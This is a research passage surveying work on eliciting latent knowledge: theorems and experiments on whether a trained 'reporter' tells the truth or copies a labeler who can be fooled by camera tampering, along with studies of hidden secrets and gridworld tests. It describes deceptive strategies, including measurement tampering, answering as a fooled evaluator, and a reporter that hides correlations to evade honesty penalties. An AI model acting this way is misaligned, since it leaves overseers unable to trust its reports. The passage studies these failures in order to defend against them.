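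*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), however, shows that in its mathematical setting, training on biased labels does not generally converge on the right answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on the truth, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the test cases differ from the training cases. A photograph that completely fools the labeler produces a confidently wrong label.

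### When every label is right

The second theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss the subtle faults in code written to deceive. An AI that says whether the code is correct and one that says what the engineer would say earn the same reward throughout training, but they give different answers on the deceptive code.

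The proof has three steps:

1. One possible goal is to give the true answer and another is to match the evaluator. Under the training conditions, both have the same best policies.
2. Some agent pursues the second goal competently under all conditions. It performs perfectly in training.
3. Outside training, in a case where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer. If the training strategy is indifferent among agents that perform perfectly in training, it may produce this one.

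By the theorem, the training strategy may produce a copy of the labeler, but the theorem gives no probability. The same strategy may instead produce an honest agent, which also performs perfectly in training.

Rewarding honesty does not remove the problem. Friedl and colleagues compare ELK with scoring rules for forecasters and with auctions in which the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. These methods work while the reward lasts, and scoring rules also require someone to learn the true outcome. ELK needs an agent that stays honest after training, when nobody is checking and no reward depends on the answer.

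### What the proofs assume

Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that each question refers to exactly one of them, which rules out ontology mismatch. They also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. Relaxing either assumption would probably make honesty harder to obtain.

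The first theorem also relies on an earlier result about what capable agents must have learned, so it inherits two conditions. The best policy must change when the world changes, and the agent's answer can affect its reward but must not affect anything else the reward depends on. A reporter that trains on recorded episodes meets the second condition, because its answers cannot alter a recording. The condition can fail once the reporter's answers help determine which plans the vault carries out.

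The second theorem depends most heavily on indifference. In this formalism, an agent is only a rule specifying which policy it follows under which conditions, so no strategy based on behaviour can distinguish two agents that behave alike in training. A method that reads activations can. If one reporter's answers depend on the part of the predictor that tracks the diamond and another's depend only on the pixels, an experimenter could keep the first and discard the second. The proof does not cover such methods, but they may still fail. The activations may encode both where the diamond is and what the footage will look like, and a probe trained on the labeler's answers could fit them equally well using either.

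Developers can also try to break the tie by penalising suspicious patterns across many answers. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, certain plans repeatedly access one location in the vault's memory. The predictor has learned that this helps corrupt the camera, and it predicts successful tampering in 49% of these episodes and a successful defence of the diamond in 1%. The labeler notices the memory access but sees no significance in it, and gives tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each.

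The footage shows a diamond in about half of these episodes. A human simulator has to attribute each of these diamonds to either tampering or a real defence, so it reports each explanation in about 25% of episodes and almost never reports both. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of episodes. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of episodes, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if they are independent. Penalising the unexplained negative correlation in the human simulator's reports therefore favours the direct translator, and requires no labelled cases of covert tampering.

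Christiano and colleagues then describe a reporter that cheats by starting from the labeler's beliefs, finding the correlations that would be penalized, and adjusting its answers to hide them. The Alignment Research Center also considered a simpler proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. It has a similar weakness, because a bad reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that the labeler would consider possible.

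### Measurement tampering in a Python vault

Roger and colleagues came closest to testing the tie experimentally. Each episode in their vault is a short computer program. It puts a diamond in a list, runs one to four actions by a protector and three to five by a robber, and then takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond". The ground truth is whether a diamond is still in the list when the program ends. In one faked success, the protector's code falsifies the shine and description measurements, and the robber then removes the diamond but an equally hard rock remains.

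The 5,000 trusted episodes use 29 types of action that never make all three measurements falsely positive. The 20,000 untrusted episodes add 76 harder types, and in 10% of these episodes all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone. The rule "all three measurements are positive" stands in for the labeler. It is always right on the trusted episodes and wrong on that 10% of the untrusted ones. A small language model for code learned to predict the individual measurements well, with an AUROC of 0.97.

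The obvious method trains a classifier on the trusted episodes and hopes that it will recognise fakes. Roger and colleagues compared it with four others:

- One trains a probe to recognise episodes in which the measurements disagree, on the theory that disagreement is a sign of failed tampering.
- Another trains a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that faked successes look the least like trusted ones.
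- A third deletes the direction in the activations that encodes "all measurements are positive", then trains a probe on the trusted episodes using what is left.
- The last leaves some untrusted episodes out when training the model's overall verdict.

All four beat the simple baselines in the vault. The paper is inconsistent about how much room for improvement remained. One passage says that the four come close to a probe trained on the truth, and another says that none does.

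Three other datasets gave weaker results. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditors instead. A probe trained on the truth separated real from faked profits almost perfectly, but no method without access to the truth did nearly as well. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank faked profits above real ones. In a dataset of computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong, the new methods did worse than the simple baselines.

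Training on correct labels for easy cases therefore did not reliably produce classifiers that detect the truth. It is less clear whether the classifiers had become human simulators, because the score does not distinguish copying from guessing. The scores below 0.5 suggest that some classifiers had learned some other rule that happened to fit the trusted stories.

### Models that answer as Bob

Mallen and colleagues built both routes into ordinary language models. They fine-tuned each of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels are correct when the prompt names Alice and systematically wrong when it names Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

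Bob's errors are perfectly learnable, and the models learned to reproduce them, as expected from the first theorem. Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal states for Alice's questions, where every label was right, and tested them on Bob's. The rules "report the correct answer" and "report what the model is about to output" fit the probes' training examples equally well. On Bob's questions, probes in the middle layers mostly reported the correct answer, while those in later layers were harder to predict.

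The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% on average, ranging from 40% on science questions to 92% on the best dataset. Methods trained without labels did worse. One of them, contrast-consistent search (CCS), searches for a direction in the activations that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. It recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's.

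Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without knowing the right ones. They recorded how the probes' outputs varied across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, but part of that score may come from the presence of Bob's name, which never appears in the reference cases. The Alignment Research Center has pursued a more ambitious version of the same idea, trying to determine whether a model predicts a diamond on camera for the usual reason or for an unusual one.

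The results from the quirky models are encouraging for eliciting knowledge that a model already has, but they are less informative about a reporter in a vault. The fine-tuning was light, and the models had learned arithmetic and general facts before they learned Bob's mistakes, so they already had a representation of the truth that the probes could find.

### Hidden words and distracting opinions

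In several later experiments, researchers also trained a model to conceal something and then tried to extract it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by reading its activations. A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective methods in the follow-up revealed the secret without reading activations, by writing the beginning of a reply and having the model complete it.

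*MechELK* (2026) locates candidate facts in a model's activations, tests whether changing them has an effect, and then amplifies them. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive. In all these experiments, the model's knowledge already differed from its answers before elicitation began. The experiments therefore test ways to recover knowledge despite a false answer, but not whether training on a labeler's answers would have produced that false answer.

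*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested probes trained on correct labels for an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, along with methods that use no labels. The test was a harder task, picking the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This made every method less accurate, most of them by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

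A method that follows the character's opinion makes much the same mistake as a human simulator, although nobody trained it on that character's answers. Canavan and colleagues suggest that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the model's activations, and that somebody's opinion can be more prominent than the truth. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) had already shown an extreme case, in which its label-free method did no better than chance at finding an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

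The mix of training examples mattered too. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 at separating harmless commands from malicious ones. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 in a model with 70 billion parameters, but 0.67 in one with 8 billion. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes and mixing easy labels with label-free training, but these approaches helped only in some cases and weren't reliable.

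### Telling the model how good the labeler is

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that the feedback will be flawed and describe the flaws to the model. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, including traits such as how easily it is swayed. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model has seen, in the hope that the model will answer to that standard. They present the method as an approach to ELK. If training produces a model that imitates evaluators, they want it to imitate an ideal one.

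In the arithmetic experiment, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and says whether the answer is correct. The evaluator's suggestibility, *s*, varies from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The rewards are:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | the larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

Agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than rejecting it only when *s* is above 1. Harris and colleagues trained each version of the model nine times from different random starting points, then tested it with a prompt that described the evaluator as not suggestible at all.

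| Training | Agreement with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The bottom row averages over two different outcomes. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to adjust to the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users much as the original model did.

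The failure that the method reduced was present before training. If *s* is spread evenly over its range, a model without access to *s* gets the same average reward for always agreeing as for always telling the truth, and training without descriptions left the model almost unchanged. Correct descriptions break the tie because they indicate when honesty will get a higher reward.

A vault would be a harder case because a labeler fooled by a photograph cannot reward the reporter for recognizing that it is a photograph. The program that computed the rewards for the sums could check which were right, and whenever *s* was below 1 it gave a higher reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it. Applying the method to the vault would require varying how much the labeler can see, with one camera in some episodes and five in others, and then asking the reporter for the answers that a labeler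 who sees everything would give.

A second experiment trained a model on political articles labeled with descriptions of their slant. When later asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without the descriptions and 82.0% for the original model, which had never trained on the slanted articles. The descriptions undid a good part of the damage from the biased data, but not all of it. An AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles graded the results, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

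### A reporter that reasons for itself

The online essay *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the problem with a human simulator is the reporter's structure, not an attempt to please anyone. A reporter should look up answers in the predictor, but if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, it may be easier for the reporter to work out the answers itself from the same inputs. The human simulator is one such reporter, whose own reasoning happens to resemble a person's.

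On this account, the wrong answers come from a lack of ability. A reporter that has learned to answer questions a person can answer has had no chance to learn to answer harder ones. The essay argues that, with perfect labels, a reporter would more naturally learn to work out the answer than to work out what a person would say, which adds a step. It concedes that the more human bias the labels show, the more likely the reporter is to model the labeler. It also warns that the predictor itself may contain a representation of what people think, which may be easier to read off than the truth.

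The essay's account fits the second route better than the first. When labels contain learnable mistakes, a reporter of any structure has to reproduce them to get the lowest loss. When all the labels are right, training doesn't reward copying the labeler's weaknesses, though a reporter that does its own reasoning might develop different ones. Cleaner labels therefore help prevent copying, but a reporter that does its own reasoning also needs some pressure to use what the predictor has inferred.

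A vault test can distinguish a copy of the labeler from a reporter that reasons for itself if the labeler has a distinctive blind spot. Suppose the scripted labeler overlooks any photograph tilted by less than two degrees, and no such photograph appears in the labelled episodes. In the test, the diamond is gone, but a photograph tilted by one degree conceals this. A faithful copy of the labeler would answer that the diamond is safe, while a reporter that reasons for itself might notice the crooked edge and answer that it is gone. If the photograph were perfectly straight, both would answer that the diamond is safe, and only a reporter that reads the predictor would answer that it is gone.

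The experimenter can also edit the predictor's belief about the diamond and see whether the reporter's answer changes, or train a second reporter on the frames and actions alone. If the second reporter gives the same answers as the first, including the same wrong ones, the first has probably gained nothing from the predictor's knowledge.

### Has anyone run the whole test?

A search of the published literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that runs the whole test in a simulated world. Such an experiment would train a predictor on rendered observations, train a reporter on the answers of a labeler who can be fooled, and grade the reporter's answers against a log of the true state. Several experiments include some of these parts.

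*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020) includes a predictor and something close to a reporter. Its agents learned to predict what they would observe in a three-dimensional world containing objects of different shapes and colours. A separate network then learned to answer English questions from the agents' internal states, and its training did not alter the agents. It answered questions about objects and their properties and positions well enough to show that the agents had encoded such facts. The setup has no fallible labeler, so a direct translator and a human simulator never disagree.

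*HalluWorld* (2026) tests language models on 839 questions about 33 gridworld levels and grades the replies automatically from the state of the world. The models receive each level as a text description or a grid of characters, and some questions allow "can't determine" as an answer. The benchmark measures whether existing models make things up, and does not train a reporter.

The Python vault of Roger and colleagues reproduces every part of the setup, including a labeling rule that tampering can defeat. But its world is a few lines of code with three yes-or-no measurements, and the model reads the full text of every action. A fuller test could start from the 2020 experiment but train the question-answering network on answers from a scripted labeler with access only to the images. The training set would exclude the labeler's mistakes, and the test would add covert swaps and blocked cameras.

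## Are simulated worlds too simple for the failure to arise as it would in reality?

A reporter tested in a gridworld might expose every covert swap. The Alignment Research Center expected toy problems to be easy in this way, because in them there is little reason for copying the labeler to be simpler than translating the predictor's state. Whether a simulated world is too simple therefore depends largely on how complex translating is compared with copying. Christiano and colleagues compared the two in their example based on Conway's Game of Life.

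### A world of cells, seen as counts

The Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

These rules are the world's whole physics, and they fit in a short table. Some patterns keep their shape under them. A glider, for example, is an arrangement of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they infer objects from how these numbers change, much as someone infers an apple from a shiny red blob.

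| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active patch | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable patch | Varies | Stays still | An active patch settles, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | An active patch decays, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | An active patch decays, on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | An active patch decays, on 1% of steps |
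| D (a glider) | 5 | Moves diagonally | An active patch emits it, on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves in a straight line | An active patch emits it, on 0.1% of steps |

The predictor has learned the real rules. It assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid, discards the histories whose counts contradict the observations, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. People reason the same way about histories of objects.

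Now someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator works as follows:

1. It looks up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object.
2. It checks each history that the predictor still considers possible for that pattern, at that place and time.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain the pattern.

The human simulator takes a detour through the observations:

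1. For each of the predictor's histories, it computes the counts that people would see.
2. It sets the cells aside and works out which histories of objects people would infer from those counts, and how probable people would find each one.
3. It adds up the probability of the object histories with the object in the right place, weighting each result by the predictor's probability for the original history.

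*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, notes from a week's work with Christiano before the full report, describes a case where the two procedures disagree. People rely on a thick wall of still cells. An adversary turns part of it into "soup", a patch that keeps changing, but this soup regulates its cell count so it looks like the wall.

In an invented example, people initially think a patch is equally likely to be still or soup, and that soup keeps the same count from one frame to the next half the time. If the count stays the same ten times in a row, which soup had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing, people become 99.9% sure that the wall is intact. The human simulator therefore answers 99.9%, while the direct translator answers 0% because no history that the predictor considers possible contains a still wall.

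### When copying is the shorter program

Christiano gives the general reason to worry in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. The direct translator needs a map from every situation in the predictor's model to a situation in people's model, while the human simulator needs only people's beliefs about the world and about what they would see in each situation.

In the Game of Life, the map is the list of cell patterns. Christiano and colleagues assume that searching the grid for a pattern and computing the counts both take little code, so the comparison is between the list of patterns, which only the direct translator needs, and people's rules for how objects behave, which only the human simulator needs. An object with twice as many cells has a pattern that takes about twice as much code to write down. The rules for its behaviour grow more slowly, since a ship of 10,000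 cells can still simply move in a straight line.

They make the same argument about computing time. The direct translator has to check every cell of the pattern. If people's objects are larger, their observations are presumably coarser too, so the work of matching observations to objects grows more slowly than the number of cells.

Suppose, as an invented example, that for an object of *n* cells the direct translator takes *n* bits to write down and the human simulator takes 5,000 + 20√*n* bits. The human simulator then becomes the shorter of the two once the object exceeds about 6,600 cells.

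| Cells in the object | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5,045 | Direct translator |
| 100 | 100 | 5,200 | Direct translator |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,632 | Direct translator |
| 6,628 | 6,628 | 6,628 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | Human simulator |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 25,000 | Human simulator |

The human simulator is shorter than the direct translator above roughly 6,600 cells. A tester who stopped at 100 cells would have no warning of this, because the direct translator is shorter by 5,040 bits at 5 cells and by 5,100 bits at 100. Its advantage shrinks and disappears only at larger sizes.

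The argument's weak point is its figure of *n* bits, which applies to irregular patterns. A regular pattern takes far fewer bits to describe, because a program can store one small piece and repeat it. A diamond is a crystal, so its pattern of atoms might have a short description however big the stone is. A thief is a better example of an object that needs a long description, since thieves come in countless arrangements of atoms and none of them repeats neatly.

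Christiano also called the general argument shaky. One possible answer to it is that the map may save at least as much storage as it takes up, because a system that already has its own model of the world could use the map to derive most of people's model instead of storing that model separately.

It is also uncertain whether training favours the shorter program. Harris and colleagues review evidence that networks trained by gradient descent fit simpler functions first, but a function that is simple for a network need not be a short program. They cite an experiment in which practising a task without labels helped a strong model recover the truth when it later learned from a weaker model's flawed answers. This suggests that a concept becomes easier to use once the network represents it clearly. A predictor that tracks the diamond would make the direct translator easier to learn in the same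 way, and counting the program's bits does not capture this effect.

### Penalties that might favour the direct translator

Penalizing some property other than wrong answers could break the tie between the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties and found a counterexample to each. Simple worlds make some of these penalties look more effective than they are and others less effective.

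The most obvious remedy is to penalize complexity. To answer even one question, the human simulator must model how people think, while a direct translator that only finds diamonds needs only the concept of a diamond. But as the predictor grows, the translator may become more complex, while the human simulator does not. If the predictor represents the world as fundamental fields, a reporter that counts the people in a room has to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, and molecules into bodies. A gridworld has no such layers, so a complexity penalty would probably work there whether or not it works in reality.

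A penalty on computing time is more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the direct translator can look up the result, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the footage to a belief for every question. This advantage could persist as models grow, but only if the training questions are hard enough to make the labeler's reasoning slow. A question that requires decrypting a message is too hard to be useful, because neither reporter could answer it. In a gridworld, a scripted labeler may be a program that just looks for a diamond in the last frame. Imitating that program takes almost no time, so the penalty might well favour the human simulator, and we would learn little about whether the penalty works when the labeler has to think.

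Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the footage last, which makes a reporter that depends on the footage suspicious. The penalty adds up all the computation needed to reach whatever the reporter reads. Christiano and colleagues defeat it with a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine what people will believe therefore needs less computation than one that waits for the facts. A simulated vault can include this thief, but the problem would never appear in a vault where every theft comes before the tampering.

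Simple worlds give the remaining penalty an unfair test. This penalty applies to reporters that are compatible with many predictors. A human simulator works with any predictor that produces footage, while a direct translator works with only one. The translator might check, for example, whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in any other network. A bad reporter can escape the penalty by storing a description of one predictor and outputting nonsense when paired with a different one. This is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, as it is in the Game of Life, where the same three rules apply to every cell.

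A realistic predictor would need a far longer description than a gridworld predictor, because it would have to model rooms, cameras and people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would make the penalty work, since a human simulator already contains a description of people, which could shorten that part of the predictor's description, but they leave the question open. The penalty's failure in a gridworld is therefore weak evidence that it would fail in reality.

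### Which of the two is cheap?

A gridworld usually stores the diamond's position as one or two variables, and a predictor trained on its coloured tiles will probably encode the position in an easily readable form. This makes it very easy for a reporter to learn to translate what the predictor knows, so the test may hide the failure. The test may instead exaggerate the failure if the labeler is a script of a few lines, because the reporter can very easily learn to copy it. Many convenient tests have both features, so their results could depend on small details of the design.

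| Translating | Copying | Example | Most informative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Gridworld with a short script as labeler | None, because small details could decide it |
| Cheap | Expensive | Gridworld where the labeler must combine clues from many frames | The reporter copies the labeler anyway |
| Expensive | Cheap | Game of Life with large, irregular objects and a short script | The reporter translates anyway |
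| Expensive | Expensive | Detailed physical world with people as labelers | Either, because it is closest to the vault |

The two middle rows offer the clearest evidence because they cover reporters that learn the more complex strategy. If reporters copy the labeler even where translation is much simpler, the failure does not depend on a complicated predictor. If they translate even where copying is much simpler, simplicity matters less than Christiano and colleagues feared.

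Replacing the script with people does not necessarily make copying hard. A reporter only has to reproduce the person's answers to these questions about these images, not the person's mind. If everyone who looks at a gridworld says "safe" whenever they see a diamond tile, their answers are as easy to copy as the script's. Copying becomes hard when the answer takes real reasoning, for example when a labeler has to compare a shadow in one frame with the guard's position in another.

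The experimenter can measure how difficult each task is by training probes of increasing size on a mix of episodes that includes covert swaps. Some probes learn the true answers from the log, and the others learn the labeler's answers. For each task, the size of the smallest probe that reaches, say, 99% accuracy is a rough measure of difficulty, and so is the number of examples it needs. Anyone who publishes a result from a simulated vault should include these measurements for both tasks.

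### Concepts that do not match

Translation is harder the further the predictor's concepts are from the labeler's. Christiano and colleagues describe several kinds of ontology mismatch. People might think in solid objects while the predictor thinks in atoms, an example they find useful as an illustration but unlikely. The predictor might instead use higher-level concepts that people lack, such as principles of sociology that predict events without reference to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and we have no words for them.

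A predictor trained on a world with simple laws may not learn simple concepts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planets that move by Newton's laws. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A model that used Newtonian concepts should have learned this task easily, but its force predictions were poor and implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems.

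Vafa and colleagues used a similar test on models trained on the board game Othello. They found that the models tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal. A predictor in a vault could similarly treat two situations alike because the camera will show the same thing next.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem with the orbits to a few design choices. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. A linear readout recovered position from these symbols' embeddings with an *R*² of only about 0.86. In simpler tests with a swinging point, doubling the number of symbols multiplied the unexplained share of the variance by about 2.5, while doubling the training data divided it by about 2.2.

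Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers solved this problem, and adding noise to the training data kept small errors from building up. The concepts the model learned then depended on how much of the past it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler did, but with only the last few positions, it computed forces, as Newton did.

One simulated world can therefore produce predictors with different concepts, which helps test designers. An experimenter could train a Keplerian and a Newtonian predictor on the same orbits, attach a reporter to each, and ask both the same questions about forces. If the reporter on the Keplerian predictor copied the labeler more often, the mismatch in concepts would be the likely cause, since the world, the labeler and the questions would be the same.

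However, the experiment would need careful questions. A model that only continues ellipses may not represent force, in which case a wrong answer about force shows ignorance rather than a failure to report what it knows. The force can be calculated from the ellipse, but it is debatable whether a model that has never done the calculation knows the result.

There are also reasons to expect different agents' concepts to agree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and that researchers can often join parts of separately trained networks together. They also prove when one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two sets of observations, and each agent's concepts fully explain how the two sets are related. Then one agent can guarantee that its concept is a function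 of the other's, whatever concepts the other uses, if and only if its own concept can also be worked out from either set alone. Temperature is such a concept for a gas, because any large portion of the gas reveals it.

In a vault, the two sets could be the motor commands and the frames after a photograph falls off the lens. If each set shows whether the diamond is gone, and nothing else connects them, then any predictor whose concepts explain the connection must contain that fact. If the photograph never falls, the later frames don't show whether the diamond is gone, and the guarantee no longer holds. This agrees with the earlier advice to make hidden facts visible later.

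The theorem proves that a translation exists, but the translation could still be enormously long. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. This assumption fails if the photograph fools the labeler, because the labeler does not expect an empty pedestal when the photograph falls.

Researchers have also tried to find the translation from the structure of the two models alone. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed choosing the map that lets each model simulate the other most accurately, including what each predicts about sensory data. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* shows why the sensory data matter: if the two models only have to change in step, a map can send every situation to an empty grid, where nothing ever happens. Christiano and colleagues believe that even the full proposal is open to the kind of counterexample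 that defeats their penalties. A small simulated world is a good place to check this, because the experimenter can write down the correct map and compare it with the one the method chooses.

### People in the training data

A predictor trained on real footage has to model people, because people appear in the footage and their behaviour depends on what they believe. A reporter attached to this predictor could reuse that model to imitate the labeler. A typical gridworld has no people to model, so the reporter has to learn the labeler's rule from the labels alone.

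Christiano and colleagues give this possibility only a short appendix, because a reporter that cannot reuse the predictor's model of people could still learn its own, and they want a method that works in that harder case too. This makes sense in a search for guarantees. But in an experiment that measures how often the failure occurs, anything that makes reusing the model easier could change the result. If so, a world without people probably makes the failure look rarer than it would be in reality.

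*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) raises the same concern about its own results. Its strong models had no earlier training in predicting what their weaker supervisors would say, while future models will have had a lot of practice predicting what people say. The paper concludes that future models may therefore imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than its strong models imitated a weak model's errors, so its results may look better than they should.

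An experimenter could add this feature by placing a guard in the vault. The guard follows the same rule as the scripted labeler, watching a monitor and raising the alarm when the diamond disappears from the screen. To predict the guard's movements, the predictor has to work out what the guard believes. Its activations will contain both "the diamond is gone" and "the guard thinks the diamond is there", and a reporter trained on easy cases could read either one. The experimenter could put the guard in none, a tenth or half of the predictor's training episodes and see whether the reporter copies the guard's belief more often as the model of the guard becomes more useful.

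In some episodes, the guard would have to be off camera or respond after a delay. Otherwise, the reporter might learn to answer by checking whether the guard is running.

### Plans beyond the labeler's understanding

Anyone can learn the rules of a gridworld in a few minutes, so a sufficiently careful labeler could work out every trick possible in it. If the labeler knows all the rules, no test episode can distinguish a direct translator from a bad reporter that imitates an ideally careful observer. Such a reporter misses only tricks that rely on physics no person knows.

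The labeler therefore has to be ignorant of at least one rule. The people in the Game of Life, for example, have a list of objects that does not include the glider gun, a pattern that produces gliders indefinitely, so they take it for ordinary soup. When an honest AI tells them that a billion gliders are about to come out of it, they think this is almost impossible. A labeler like this would mark the true answer wrong, which is another reason to keep such episodes out of the reporter's training data.

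Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI to teach people the missing rules. They doubt that this teaching would always keep up with what a network learns, because gradient descent may discover useful regularities with much less computation than anything resembling science. For example, a network might learn to predict how proteins fold long before anyone could train a system that explains why a particular protein folds as it does.

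The test can leave out questions about the unknown rule. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano tentatively argues that events people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences that people can understand. A labeler may have no concept of the machinery that removed the diamond, but still understands what it means for the diamond to be gone. An experimenter can therefore invent a strange law of physics, hide it from the labeler, let the vault's planner exploit it, and ask only where the diamond is. Such a law is probably the easiest of the missing features to add.

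### Are the models still too weak?

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues gave the weakness of existing models as a reason to do theoretical work. Some of the problems they cared about were hard to test, and they feared there would be little time between when testing became easy and when the problems had to be solved. They still thought some experiments were worthwhile, and Christiano called for experiments with existing models in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Their concern about weak models applied mainly to the failure in which a model understands the world in its own terms but reports what a person would believe.

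That failure requires a model of what people believe, and language models in 2026 have one good enough for researchers to use. *KnowSim* (2026) simulates users who learn during a conversation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes each user's messages and updates a record of what the user knows. The researchers compare the simulated users' judgements with those of paid participants.

*KnowledgeGain* (2026) simulates people who read science news. A language model answers questions from background knowledge, reads an article, forms a short memory of it, and answers again. The researchers had to limit the model to make it resemble a person. They took the article away before the second round of questions so that it couldn't look up the answers, and made it sample its answers from a range of possibilities because it was otherwise too confident. They then adjusted the simulation to match real readers'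 results. A reporter would not need anyone to make these adjustments, because a labeler's answers would supply the same information during training.

Even fairly small models can adapt to a description of their evaluator. When Harris and colleagues varied this description after training, their arithmetic model accepted more wrong sums the more easily swayed the evaluator seemed. Versions trained without descriptions, or with shuffled ones, made about the same number of mistakes whatever the description said. Harris and colleagues deliberately kept their experiments small, with one question and one short answer at a time, so these results are a lower limit on what models can do.

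The objection that models are too weak is therefore much weaker when applied to imitating people. It still applies to many simulated vaults because their predictors are usually small networks trained from scratch on one simulated world. The training data contains no people or sentences, so these networks may not meet ARC's condition that the model understand the question.

Starting from a large pretrained model would fix this, but it would make both copying and translating easier. The model would already have learned a lot about what people believe, which helps with copying, and its training data would include many honest descriptions of rooms, thefts and broken cameras, which helps with translating into honest answers. Nobody can tell in advance which effect is larger, but the experimenter could run the same vault twice, once with a predictor trained from scratch and once with a pretrained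 one, and measure how difficult translating and copying are in each.

### What an experimenter can adjust

A defender of simulated worlds can reply that designers can add any missing feature, for example by making translation harder or by including people. This reply works well for some features and badly for others.

| Missing feature | How to add it | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|
| Long translations | Build objects from more cells, in irregular patterns | Translations that nobody could write |
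| A labeler who is hard to copy | Require clues from many frames and cameras | The full range of human reasoning, unless people do the labelling |
| People the predictor has to model | Add guards who act on what they see | The variety of real people |
| Plans beyond the labeler's understanding | Keep some of the world's rules from the labeler | Rules that the experimenter doesn't know either |
| Unfamiliar concepts in the predictor | Change how much of the past it sees, or how it receives positions | Control over how messy the concepts are |

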